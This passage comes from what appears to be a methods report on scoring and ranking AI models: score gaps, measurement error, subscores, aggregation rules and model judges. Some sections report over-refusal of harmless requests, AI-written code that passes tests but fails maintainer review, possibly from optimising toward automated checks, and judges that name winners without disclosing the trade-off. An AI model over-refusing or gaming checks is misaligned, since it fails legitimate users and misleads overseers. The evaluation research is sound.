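Evaluators can reduce the distortion by testing both models through the same kind of access, with the same prompts, number of attempts and judge. They can list separately whatever they found through extra access to one of them. Two independent teams can also estimate the total number of failures, including those neither team found, with a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 8 failures, the other finds 6, and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6/4, or 12. The estimate will usually be too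 low, because both teams tend to find the obvious failures.

Open weights make some checks easier but do not make the developer transparent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. The five developers of open models averaged 50 on the Transparency Index, compared with 35 for the eight others, but three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged only 30.

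An auditability rubric should give credit for letting outsiders keep a fixed copy of the model, as well as for documents. All six open models in the ten-model audit score 0.33 for auditability, although an outsider can keep an exact copy of each and rerun it. The developer of a closed model can change its weights, filters or instructions without changing the product's name, so an auditor may be unable to reproduce a failure found a month earlier.

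## How to read a gap between two scores

The 35-point gap between Model A's scores for helpfulness (85) and auditability (50) means little because the two scales have no common unit, even though both run from 0 to 100. If helpfulness is the share of answers that graders accept and auditability is a weighted count of logs and documents, subtracting one from the other is like subtracting a weight from a height.

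Even on a single scale, equal differences in score may not mean equal differences in what the score measures. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post about measuring AI progress, argues that a small rise in a benchmark score can go with a very large rise in capability, and vice versa. If a score is the share of acceptable answers, a rise from 85 to 95 removes two thirds of the bad answers, while a rise from 50 to 60 removes a fifth.

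### Comparing each score with a reference group

An evaluator can make the two scores comparable by asking how far each one is from the average of a reference group, measured in standard deviations:

z = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the group's helpfulness scores have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 4, and its auditability scores have a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15.

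| | Helpfulness | Auditability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +1.25 | +0.33 | 0.92 in favour of helpfulness |
| Model B | −1.25 | +1.67 | 2.92 in favour of auditability |

Compared with the rest of the group, B has a far more uneven profile than A, even though B's raw scores are only 5 points apart and A's are 35 apart. B's 75 for helpfulness is low for this group, and its 70 for auditability is high. The spread of real scores can differ just as much between rubrics, as it did for capability and auditability in the ten-model audit by Ulurmak and Kurban.

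The result depends on which models are in the group. If the group's average helpfulness were 88 instead of 80, A would stand at −0.75 for helpfulness and +0.33 for auditability, so its gap would favour auditability even though A itself had not changed. An evaluator should therefore choose the group before looking at the gaps, and it should suit the decision, such as the models a buyer could use.

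Standard scores are also uncertain when the group is small. With 20 models and roughly normal scores, a standard deviation of 4 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.0 to 5.8. A's +1.25 for helpfulness could be anything from about 0.9 to 1.6, even if the group's mean were exactly right.

A standard score shows how a model compares with others in its group, but not whether the model is good enough. If every model in the group keeps poor logs, the best of them will still have a high standard score for auditability. A buyer who needs complete logs should look at what a raw score of 70 means in practice.

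### How much of the gap could be noise

Both scores contain measurement error, so the gap between them contains error from both. Suppose the reliabilities are 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.80 for auditability. On the raw scales, the standard errors are 4 × √0.15, or 1.5 points, and 15 × √0.20, or 6.7 points. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, warn against comparing standard errors across scoring procedures, because each is in the units of its own scale. In standard deviations, the two errors are much closer, at 0.39 and 0.45.

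Harvill (1991), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Standard Error of Measurement*, gives the formula for the standard error of the gap. For standardised scores it is

SE = √(2 − r_xx − r_yy)

where r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities. Here it is √0.35, or 0.59. At the usual 95 per cent level, a gap has to exceed 1.96 × 0.59, or 1.16. A's gap of 0.92 is therefore within the noise, while B's gap of 2.92 is well outside it.

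Report writers often draw a bar of one standard error either side of each score and treat bars that don't overlap as a real difference. This could easily mislead a reader about Model A. Its bars would run from 0.86 to 1.64 for helpfulness and from −0.11 to 0.78 for auditability, so they wouldn't overlap. But if A's true standing were the same on both tests, errors of this size would still produce a gap of 0.92 or more about 12 per cent of the time. Harvill advises readers to be wary of reports that present such differences as certain.

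Checking more gaps makes it more likely that some will be large by chance. A report with ten separate scores has 45 pairs. Even if a model's true standing were the same on all ten, the gaps in about two of those pairs would exceed the 95 per cent limit.

Extreme gaps will also tend to shrink when someone repeats the tests. The best estimate of a true score lies between the observed score and the group mean, and it lies closer to the mean when reliability is lower:

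estimated true score = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

For Model B this gives 0.85 × −1.25, or −1.06, for helpfulness and 0.80 × 1.67, or 1.33, for auditability. The estimated gap is 2.40 instead of 2.92. Someone who picked B out of a hundred models because its gap was the largest should expect the gap to be smaller if B is scored again.

The choice of reference group affects the error too. Suppose a buyer compares A and B only with models sold to large companies, whose auditability scores have a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10. The error is still 6.7 points on the raw scale, but it now makes up more of the variation in scores, so reliability falls from 0.80 to 0.55. If helpfulness is treated as before, a gap must now exceed 1.52, rather than 1.16, to count as real. But A's auditability is now 1.5 standard deviations below average, which makes its gap 2.75, and B's gap is 1.75.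 Both gaps exceed the new limit, so this buyer would reach a different conclusion about A from the same raw scores.

These calculations are accurate only if the reliabilities in them are. Lee and Harris say a tester should decide what would vary if someone repeated the measurement, then choose a reliability estimate that includes those sources of error. If the 0.85 and 0.80 came only from rerunning a judge on the same answers, the limit of 1.16 would be too low.

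A single standard error can also be wrong for a particular model, because the error can vary with the score. Harvill cites a comparison of three school tests in which the error was largest in the middle of the raw scale, often more than twice its smallest value. If both of A's scores came from 100 independent pass-or-fail items, the standard error would be 3.6 points at 85 and 5.0 points at 50.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If a judge's misreadings move both scores in the same direction, that part of the error cancels in the subtraction, so the true standard error is below 0.59. But a judge with a strong halo effect will also pull the two scores closer to each other and hide part of any real gap.

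### Whether gaps are reliable across many models

An evaluator may want to rank many models by their gaps, for example to find those that are unusually hard to audit for how helpful they are. This needs a different statistic, the share of the variation in gaps that is not error. For standardised scores with a correlation of r_xy, Harvill's formula reduces to

reliability of the gap = [(r_xx + r_yy)/2 − r_xy] / (1 − r_xy)

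With reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.80, the results are:

| Correlation between the two scores | Standard deviation of the gaps | Reliability of the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.26 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

The error is the same in every row, but the real variation changes. When helpfulness and auditability rise and fall together, most models have similar gaps, so error makes up more of the differences between those gaps. At a correlation of 0.70, a ranking of models by their gaps would be mostly noise. One very large gap could still be real, since B's gap of 2.92 is almost five standard errors from zero in all three cases.

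Correlations this high are common among AI benchmarks. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports median rank correlations of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. (A later passage of the article reverses the two figures, evidently by mistake.) If both benchmarks had reliabilities of 0.90, the reliability of a gap would be about 0.69 across categories and 0.52 within a category. These figures are rough because the formula calls for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations, and some pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common.

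Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly with one another when they cover models from many years, so a reliability calculated for one group of models shouldn't be applied to another.

### When a separate score tells more than the total

Suppose a developer splits its helpfulness score into ten parts, such as politeness and accuracy. A buyer will assume that each part adds information beyond the total. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) proposed testing this by comparing how accurately the part's score and the total score estimate the true score for that part.

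Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, illustrate the method with an examination for trainee teachers, which had 30 questions in each of four subjects. The average mathematics score was 19.4 and its reliability was 0.85. One candidate scored 12 in mathematics and 75 overall, where the average total was 78.6. There are two ways to estimate this candidate's true mathematics score:

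from the mathematics score: 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1

from the total: 19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3

The 0.31 depends on the reliabilities, the spreads and the correlations between subjects. To decide whether the mathematics score or the total gives the better estimate, the tester compares how much of the variation in true mathematics scores each accounts for. The mathematics score's share was 0.85, which is its reliability, and the total's was 0.76, which is the squared correlation between the total and the true mathematics score. The mathematics score was therefore worth reporting. In science, the total accounted for more of the variation, at 0.79 against 0.72, so the candidate's total was a better guide to their knowledge of science than their science score. The same was true of social studies and, by a small margin, language arts.

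Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey that applied the test to 25 examinations. In 16 of them, none of the separate scores passed. Simulations suggested that, to pass, a separate score needs roughly 20 questions and a correlation with the other scores below about 0.85 after correcting for unreliability.

They also cut the teachers' examination into three parallel forms, with ten questions per subject, to show what happens with shorter tests. On one form, 384 candidates scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, which looks like a clear strength and a clear weakness. On each of the other two forms, only 68 per cent of them did better in mathematics than in science. Another 373 candidates scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science. Only about half of them did better in science on another form, partly because the science questions were harder on average.

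The test is easy to apply to Models A and B. Suppose a publisher adds the two standardised scores into a total. If their errors are unrelated, the share of the variation in true auditability that the total accounts for is

(r_xy + r_yy)² / [2 × r_yy × (1 + r_xy)]

If helpfulness and auditability correlate at 0.20, this figure is 0.52, well below the 0.80 for the auditability score itself. If they correlate at 0.70, it is 0.83, so the total would estimate a model's true auditability slightly better than the auditability score does. The publisher could then combine the total and the auditability score. In the teachers' examination, a weighted average of the subject score and the total was more accurate than either alone in all four subjects.

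Many capability scores would probably struggle to pass Haberman's test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number combining 39 benchmarks predicts models' scores on the separate benchmarks well. That finding alone can't show whether the scores would pass, because the test also requires the reliability of each score. The result would also depend on which models the sample includes.

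The test concerns only precision, so a score can pass it without being valid. A word count like the one in the first section would probably pass, since it is very reliable and unlike the other scores. A property can also be important even if its score fails the test. An auditor who needs to know whether a system keeps logs should look for the logs, however well the total score predicts whether they exist.

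### Rival explanations of a real gap

Once an evaluator has ruled out noise, a gap may still have several causes.

| Explanation | How it could arise for Model A | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Different objects | The helpfulness score describes the model, and the auditability score describes the developer's documents | Score both properties on one fixed version of the deployed system |
| Different tasks | One test uses questions about refunds, and the other uses bank transfers | Score both properties on the same tasks |
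| Different judges | A lenient judge scored helpfulness, and a strict one scored auditability | Have both judges score a shared sample on both rubrics |
| A mislabelled test | The "helpfulness" score mostly reflects the length of answers | Change length and helpfulness separately, and see which one moves the score |
| Optimisation for one rubric | The developer tuned A on the helpfulness rubric | Use a new helpfulness test that the developer has not tuned for |
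| A true difference in strengths | A solves customers' problems well but keeps incomplete logs | See whether the gap persists in other tests and in outside outcomes, such as solved cases and reconstructed incidents |
| A true trade-off | A feature that makes A more helpful also makes it harder to audit | Change that feature alone and measure both scores again |

Several of these explanations can hold at once. A developer may have tuned A for a helpfulness test that rewards length, and A may also keep poor logs. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks. A careful reading of the two rubrics is enough to find out what each score describes, whereas testing for a trade-off requires a second version of the model.

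Standardising removes causes of a gap that affect every model equally, but not those that affect A differently from the other models. If one strict judge scored auditability for every model in the reference group and took 20 points off each, A's score and the group's average would both fall by 20, so A's standing would not change. If the judge was strict only with A, or if a different judge scored A, the error would remain.

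People often confuse a difference in strengths with a trade-off, but the two call for different responses. If A just has poor logs, its developer can improve them without making A less helpful. If detailed logging slows A down and annoys customers, the developer has to choose between detailed logs and helpfulness. Correlations across models can't distinguish these cases. Wealthy developers may have both better models and better records, so the two scores could rise together across the industry even if detailed logging makes every model less helpful. Changing only the logging on one model avoids this problem, but it tests only one way of keeping logs, and a better-designed system might reduce helpfulness less.

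### Helpfulness that falls as refusals rise

Suppose a helpfulness test contains 800 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones, and gives a model credit for every request it answers. The developer of Model A tries three updates:

| Version | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 50% | 86 |
| Update 1 | 95% | 90% | 78 |
| Update 2 | 85% | 50% | 78 |
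| Update 3 | 85% | 90% | 70 |

Updates 1 and 2 both lower the helpfulness score by eight points. Update 1 refuses far more harmful requests and treats people with harmless ones exactly as before, so its score falls because the test rewards help with harmful requests. Update 2 refuses more harmless requests and is no safer. Only Update 3 is safer but worse for legitimate users. The two percentages distinguish all four versions, which neither the helpfulness score nor the refusal score can do.

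The percentages can also show whether a model has become stricter or better at telling requests apart. Suppose each request seems dangerous to some degree and the model refuses those above a threshold. If the degrees follow normal curves of equal width for harmful and harmless requests, the distance between the two curves is

d = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

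where z converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. The original version has a d of 0 − (−1.64), or 1.64. If the developer only lowered the threshold until the model refused 90 per cent of harmful requests, it would also refuse about 36 per cent of harmless ones. Update 3 refuses 15 per cent and has a d of 2.32, so it is better at telling the two apart as well as stricter. Update 1 has a d of 2.93. Real requests may not follow such neat curves, but the calculation gives a developer something to compare an update with.

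Results from 2026 suggest that refusing harmful requests trades off against answering harmless ones that look risky, but not against helpfulness in general. In the studies by Desai and colleagues and by Rivera and colleagues, models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Ordinary instructions seem to be different. Across the 100 models that Ai2 analysed, scores on IFEval, the test of instruction following, rose slightly with the trait behind refusing harmful requests (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.34), whereas a general trade-off would have made them fall. None of these three studies changed one model's strictness and measured the effect on its answers.

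Evaluators can score the two kinds of request separately without a new benchmark, because WildJailbreak already has 250 harmless requests. If a model refused 10 per cent of those, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about four points either way. That is small enough to detect Update 2's fall from 95 to 85 per cent, but not a fall of two or three points.

Ai2 found that the most informative 10 per cent of questions gave nearly the same estimates of models' underlying abilities as the full set. But a shorter test that kept only the questions most informative about the safety trait might drop WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which reflect general reasoning more than safety. The test could not then measure over-refusal.

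### Code that passes tests and fails review

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared automated and human scoring of the same code. Both scores are percentages of the same set of tasks, so their units match. Since the code is also the same, any gap between the scores must come from how the code was scored.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each one without seeing the tests that came with the human solution. Its submissions passed those tests 38 per cent of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into its project.

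| Problem | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The automated tests were good at detecting whether the code worked but not at measuring documentation or style, which were about as bad in submissions that passed as in those that failed. METR estimated that the four passing submissions needed 26 minutes more work on average, roughly a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task.

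With only four submissions, the true share of passing code that is ready to merge could be as high as 60 per cent, even if none of the four was ready. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code, and they were not the projects' maintainers, who decide what to merge.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) fixed most of these weaknesses. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Five models wrote the changes, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They were told to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any.

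Maintainers can also be inconsistent, so METR slipped in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent would become 50 per cent. On average, the automated scores were 34.9 points higher than the maintainers' before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it (standard error 2.7).

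The gap is real, but its size is less certain than that standard error suggests, because the standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68 per cent. With 47 changes, the true figure could plausibly be from 55 to 81 per cent. METR's two averages imply that about 58 per cent of attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers approved about 23 per cent. Dividing 23 by 0.55 or 0.81 instead of 0.68 gives an adjusted gap of about 16 or 30 points.

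The design also favours a gap in one direction. METR assumed the maintainers would reject every change that failed the automated tests, so before the adjustment the maintainers' score could not exceed the test score. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks, and found one task where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found far more tests that reject correct solutions, but OpenAI had picked tasks that its model kept failing. METR's 31 changes were not a random sample either, so the true rate at which the tests reject valid changes is probably between the two findings.

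The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code that had passed the automated tests included poor quality, damage to other parts of the project and failure to fix the reported problem. Only poor quality is clearly outside what the tests are meant to catch. The other two reasons mean that the tests sometimes miss broken code, so they are an imperfect measure even of whether a change works.

The gap also differed between projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, and between models. METR estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person:

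| Model | By automated tests | By maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the automated tests but ties for last on the maintainers' decisions, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. These estimates are unstable because most of the tasks are similar in length, so the order in the last column deserves little weight. The large difference between the columns is more reliable.

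Optimisation is a plausible cause of the gap. Developers often train models on tasks that a program can check, and it is easier for a program to check whether tests pass than whether documentation is clear. METR raised this possibility in 2025, but neither study tested it. If optimisation were the main cause, the gap might grow as models improved on the automated score. In the 2026 study, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model when it was released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

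There is no sign of a trade-off between code that works and code that maintainers accept. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and notes that human developers usually revise their work after review, while the models had one attempt. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap could be quite different for models from late 2026.

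## How several criteria become one verdict

A buyer choosing between Model A (85 for helpfulness, 50 for auditability) and Model B (75 and 70) might average each model's two scores with equal weight. B then wins by 72.5 to 67.5. If the buyer instead averages the standardised scores from the previous section, again with equal weight, A wins by 0.79 to 0.21.

With a weight of w on helpfulness, a model's total is

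total = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × auditability

On the raw scales, A leads by 10 points on helpfulness and trails by 20 on auditability, so A wins if w is above 0.67. On the standardised scales, A leads by 2.50 and trails by 1.33, so A wins if w is above 0.35. Both thresholds make one raw point of helpfulness worth two raw points of auditability. With equal weights, one raw point of helpfulness is worth one raw point of auditability if the raw scores are averaged, but 3.75 if the scores are standardised first, because standardising divides helpfulness by 4 and auditability by 15. Rescaling is therefore a choice of weights, even if the publisher calls them equal.

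Another common rescaling method gives the lowest score in each column a 0 and the highest a 1. With only Models A and B, each gets one 0 and one 1, so they tie. If a third model scores 80 for helpfulness and 20 for auditability, it extends the auditability scale, and A beats B by 0.80 to 0.50. If the third model scores 60 and 50 instead, it extends the helpfulness scale, and B beats A by 0.80 to 0.50. The order of A and B therefore depends on the scores of a model that comes last in both cases.

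### Five ways to combine criteria

| Rule | Verdict | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | B on raw scores, A on standardised scores (equal weights) | A gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on the other at a fixed rate |
| Minimum threshold of 60 on each | B | No amount of helpfulness makes up for auditability below 60 |
| Strict priority for helpfulness | A | No amount of auditability makes up for any loss of helpfulness |
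| Dominance | None | Higher scores are better |
| Separate reporting | None | The reader can weigh the scores |

A weighted sum relies on the strong assumption that a point on one criterion always offsets the same number of points on another. On raw scores with equal weights, a model with 100 for helpfulness and 35 for auditability ties with Model A, which has 85 and 50. The tie makes sense only if the drop in auditability from 50 to 35 does no special damage, such as leaving an auditor without usable logs.

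A minimum threshold avoids this problem if the cut-off has a practical meaning, such as the records an accident investigation needs. But small differences near the cut-off then decide whether a model passes. A model whose true auditability is exactly 60 would fail about half the time because of measurement error. Several models may also pass, or none. If the buyer raised the threshold for helpfulness to 80, neither A nor B would qualify.

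Strict priority compares models on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. Taken literally, it lets a lead of a tenth of a point in helpfulness outweigh any difference in auditability. A buyer might therefore treat gaps of less than six points as ties, but the choices can then become circular. Suppose Model C scores 80 for helpfulness and 60 for auditability. C ties with A on helpfulness and beats it on auditability. B ties with C on helpfulness and beats it on auditability. But A beats B on helpfulness by ten points, so there is no best model.

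Under the dominance rule, one model beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The rule needs no weights or common scale, but it often leaves two models unranked. If criteria were unrelated and models never tied, one model would dominate the other in 50 per cent of pairs with two criteria, and in only 6 per cent with five. Real criteria usually correlate, which makes dominance more common.

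### HELM and separate reporting

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is the best-known attempt to report many properties of language models side by side. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released it in November 2022. In its launch announcement, *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), the centre complained that nobody compared models, or covered concerns such as fairness and robustness, in a unified way. HELM measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, according to *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a smaller version.

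Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, analysed separate HELM rankings for accuracy, fairness and robustness. Each ranking still had to combine results from 14 or 16 tasks. The rankings used the mean win rate, which is how often a model beats another model, averaged over all opponents and tasks.

Some later HELM leaderboards rank models by mean score instead. One of these, HELM Arabic (Stanford CRFM, 2025), averages seven benchmarks, six mainly of knowledge and language skills and one of safety. The model with the highest mean also had the highest score on six of the seven, so its first place depended little on the weights. Its maker, Arabic.AI, helped to produce the leaderboard. For lower-ranked models, good results in school examinations could mask a poor safety score in the mean.

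HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the software, and the leaderboards stay online but receive no new evaluations. The project's front page, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still lists metrics for efficiency, bias and toxicity, so anyone can use the software to test a newer model on several criteria.

### The limits of ranking across many tasks

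Zhang and Hardt compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. This lets them apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting in 1950. Suppose a rule turns the rankings from several tasks into one overall ranking of three or more models. Arrow's theorem implies that it can't meet all of these conditions:

- a model that is ahead on every task is ahead overall;
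- no single task always decides the result;
- the order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two;
- the rule produces a consistent ranking from any possible combination of task rankings.

The mean win rate fails the third condition. Zhang and Hardt show this with nine tasks, adding Model 4 to a ranking of Models 1, 2 and 3:

| Number of tasks | Order before (best first) | Order after |
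|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Before Model 4 is added, Models 1 and 2 tie with ten head-to-head wins each. Model 2 beats Model 4 on all nine tasks, but Model 1 beats it on only six, so Model 2 moves ahead by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of the first three models hasn't changed on any task. (The paper prints 17 wins for Model 1, which doesn't affect the final order.)

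Averaging raw scores avoids this problem because one model's average does not depend on the other models, but it does depend on the scale of each task. Zhang and Hardt tested how much this matters by calculating what would happen if part of a task's answer key were random. Random answers would shrink every lead on the task without changing the models' order on it, which has the same effect as reducing the task's weight. They then used an algorithm to search for the combination of weights that changed the overall ranking most.

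The Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the benchmarks, had six tasks. Even when every task kept at least half its answer key, the worst mixture reversed 13 per cent of the pairs among the top 100 models and moved one model 45 per cent of the way through the ranking. A publisher who can't say why one task should count as much as another, rather than half as much, has little defence against halving a task's weight, though a critic could object that this is not an irrelevant change.

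Benchmarks were more sensitive when the order of the models varied more across tasks. The correlation between this variation and sensitivity was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. In more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, adding selected weaker models could move one of the leading models by at least half the length of the leaders' ranking. These results are close to worst cases, so models added to a leaderboard in the ordinary way would usually change the rankings less.

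Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that Arrow's fourth condition asks for too much. Real metrics do not produce every possible combination of rankings, and some combinations are easy to merge. They give each metric one vote on every pair of models, so a model beats another if more metrics favour it. This rule meets the third condition, but it can go round in a circle, as it did for three models on the formal logic questions in MMLU, a test of knowledge:

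| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in HELM's results for 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. Averaging each model's ranks prevents circles but breaks the third condition again. In 44 subjects, adding a model could reverse the order of two others.

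Any one of three patterns in the data guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent ranking. In the first, the models can be arranged along a line, for example from small to large, so that each metric's results peak at one point and get worse in both directions. In the second, any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every metric places one group entirely above or entirely below the other. These two patterns also require an odd number of metrics. In the third, no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

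Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of six metrics. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.65 per cent of the time, compared with 66.64 per cent for random rankings. That average is flattering, because four of the six metrics are versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match the answer. With three metrics, the results were:

| Metrics | Consistent rankings |
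|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 80.84% |

In the second row, two nearly identical accuracy metrics can outvote efficiency almost every time, so the ranking is consistent mainly because accuracy decides it. The last row better shows how the method performs when criteria really differ, and it failed there about a fifth of the time. Larger sets of models also fitted the three patterns less often.

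If there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other. If no model does, an evaluator can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning tasks, 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 had a single winner. In 18 of the remaining 19, the group was smaller than the full set of models.

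This procedure handles Arrow's theorem well but doesn't solve the problem of weights. Voting ignores the size of each lead, so GPT-4's 16-point advantage in accuracy over Qwen1.5 counts the same as GPT-3.5's advantage of 0.17 bytes over GPT-4. Adding a second version of a metric gives the property it measures another vote. With one vote per criterion, Models A and B tie.

### Testing whether a rubric names a winner

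A rubric can have the same gap. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of two answers to a question about how to get to campus. Answer A offers walking and the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria and doesn't rank them:

| Criterion | A | B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
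| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with the first weights, and B wins by the same margin with the second. The rubric allows both sets of weights, so it supports neither verdict, however accurately a judge scores the criteria. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for naming a winner in such a case without declaring the trade-off the verdict requires.

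Their test for whether a rubric names a winner starts from the differences between the two answers, x₁ to xₖ, where a positive number favours A. The evaluator states which weights are allowed and finds the lowest and highest values of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

A wins under every allowed set of weights if both values are positive, and B wins under every set if both are negative. Otherwise, the rubric supports no strict winner. This is the case for the travel answers, where the values range from −0.40 to +0.40 between the two sets of weights.

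The test still depends on the scales. Suppose a buyer gives helpfulness between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight. On raw scores, Model A's total minus Model B's ranges from −8 to −2, so B wins at every weight in that range. On standardised scores, the difference ranges from +0.20 to +0.97, so A always wins. The buyer has to choose the scales before setting the range of weights, or state the range in terms of how many points on one criterion are worth one point on another.

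### How model judges handle conflicts

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges respect the limits of a rubric. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. A program checks each answer on five criteria (correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word), so the right scores are known. One answer dominates in 2,566 pairs, the answers have equal scores in 289, and each answer is better on at least one criterion in the other 1,345.

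In the main test, judges saw only a list showing which answer won on each criterion, not the answers themselves, and were told to apply dominance. They could not use weights, priorities or majority votes, and had to label conflicts "underdetermined". Six open-weight models, answering without extended reasoning, handled every case of dominance and equality correctly. But they picked a winner in between 9 per cent (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81 per cent (GLM-4-9B) of the 1,345 conflicts.

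Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B. Across the six judges, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap, and all 577 went to the answer that won on more criteria. In those cases, the judges were in effect using the banned majority rule. Many other choices depended on position. GLM-4-9B picked the same label both times in 766 pairs and the same answer in only 176. Its high error rate is therefore weak evidence that it had a consistent trade-off of its own.

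Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. In a related test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements of conflicts. The range of 9 to 81 per cent therefore applies to small models answering without reasoning, not to model judges in general.

Better reasoning did not settle cases where the rubric left the trade-off open. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger OpenAI model, the text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, making 400 cases. When told to apply dominance, the model never picked a winner. When the prompt did not specify a trade-off, it picked a winner in 176 cases, although its own scores showed advantages on both sides in all of them. In 119 of those 176 cases (29.8 per cent of all 400), it stated no trade-off to justify the choice.

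The two prompts also asked for different output formats, which could explain part of the difference. Choosing a winner is not necessarily a mistake when a user asks which answer is better overall, but someone reading those 119 verdicts cannot tell which criterion the judge prioritized or whether it would prioritize the same one again.

A judge can also follow the rule correctly and still name a winner where people see a conflict. MultiPref, a collection of human judgements, has 23 pairs for which all four raters agreed on a conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. When GPT-6.1-sol was told to apply dominance to these pairs, it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid responses. Each verdict followed from its own scores for the three criteria, which differed from the raters' scores, so checking whether it had applied the rule correctly would not have revealed the disagreement.

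### When people supply the scores

Pan and colleagues also tested the dominance rule on human scores. In MultiPref, four people compare each pair of answers on the three criteria and also say which answer is better overall. The researchers applied dominance to one person's criterion scores and compared the result with that person's overall choice. They then replaced that person's criterion scores with the average of the other three people's scores.

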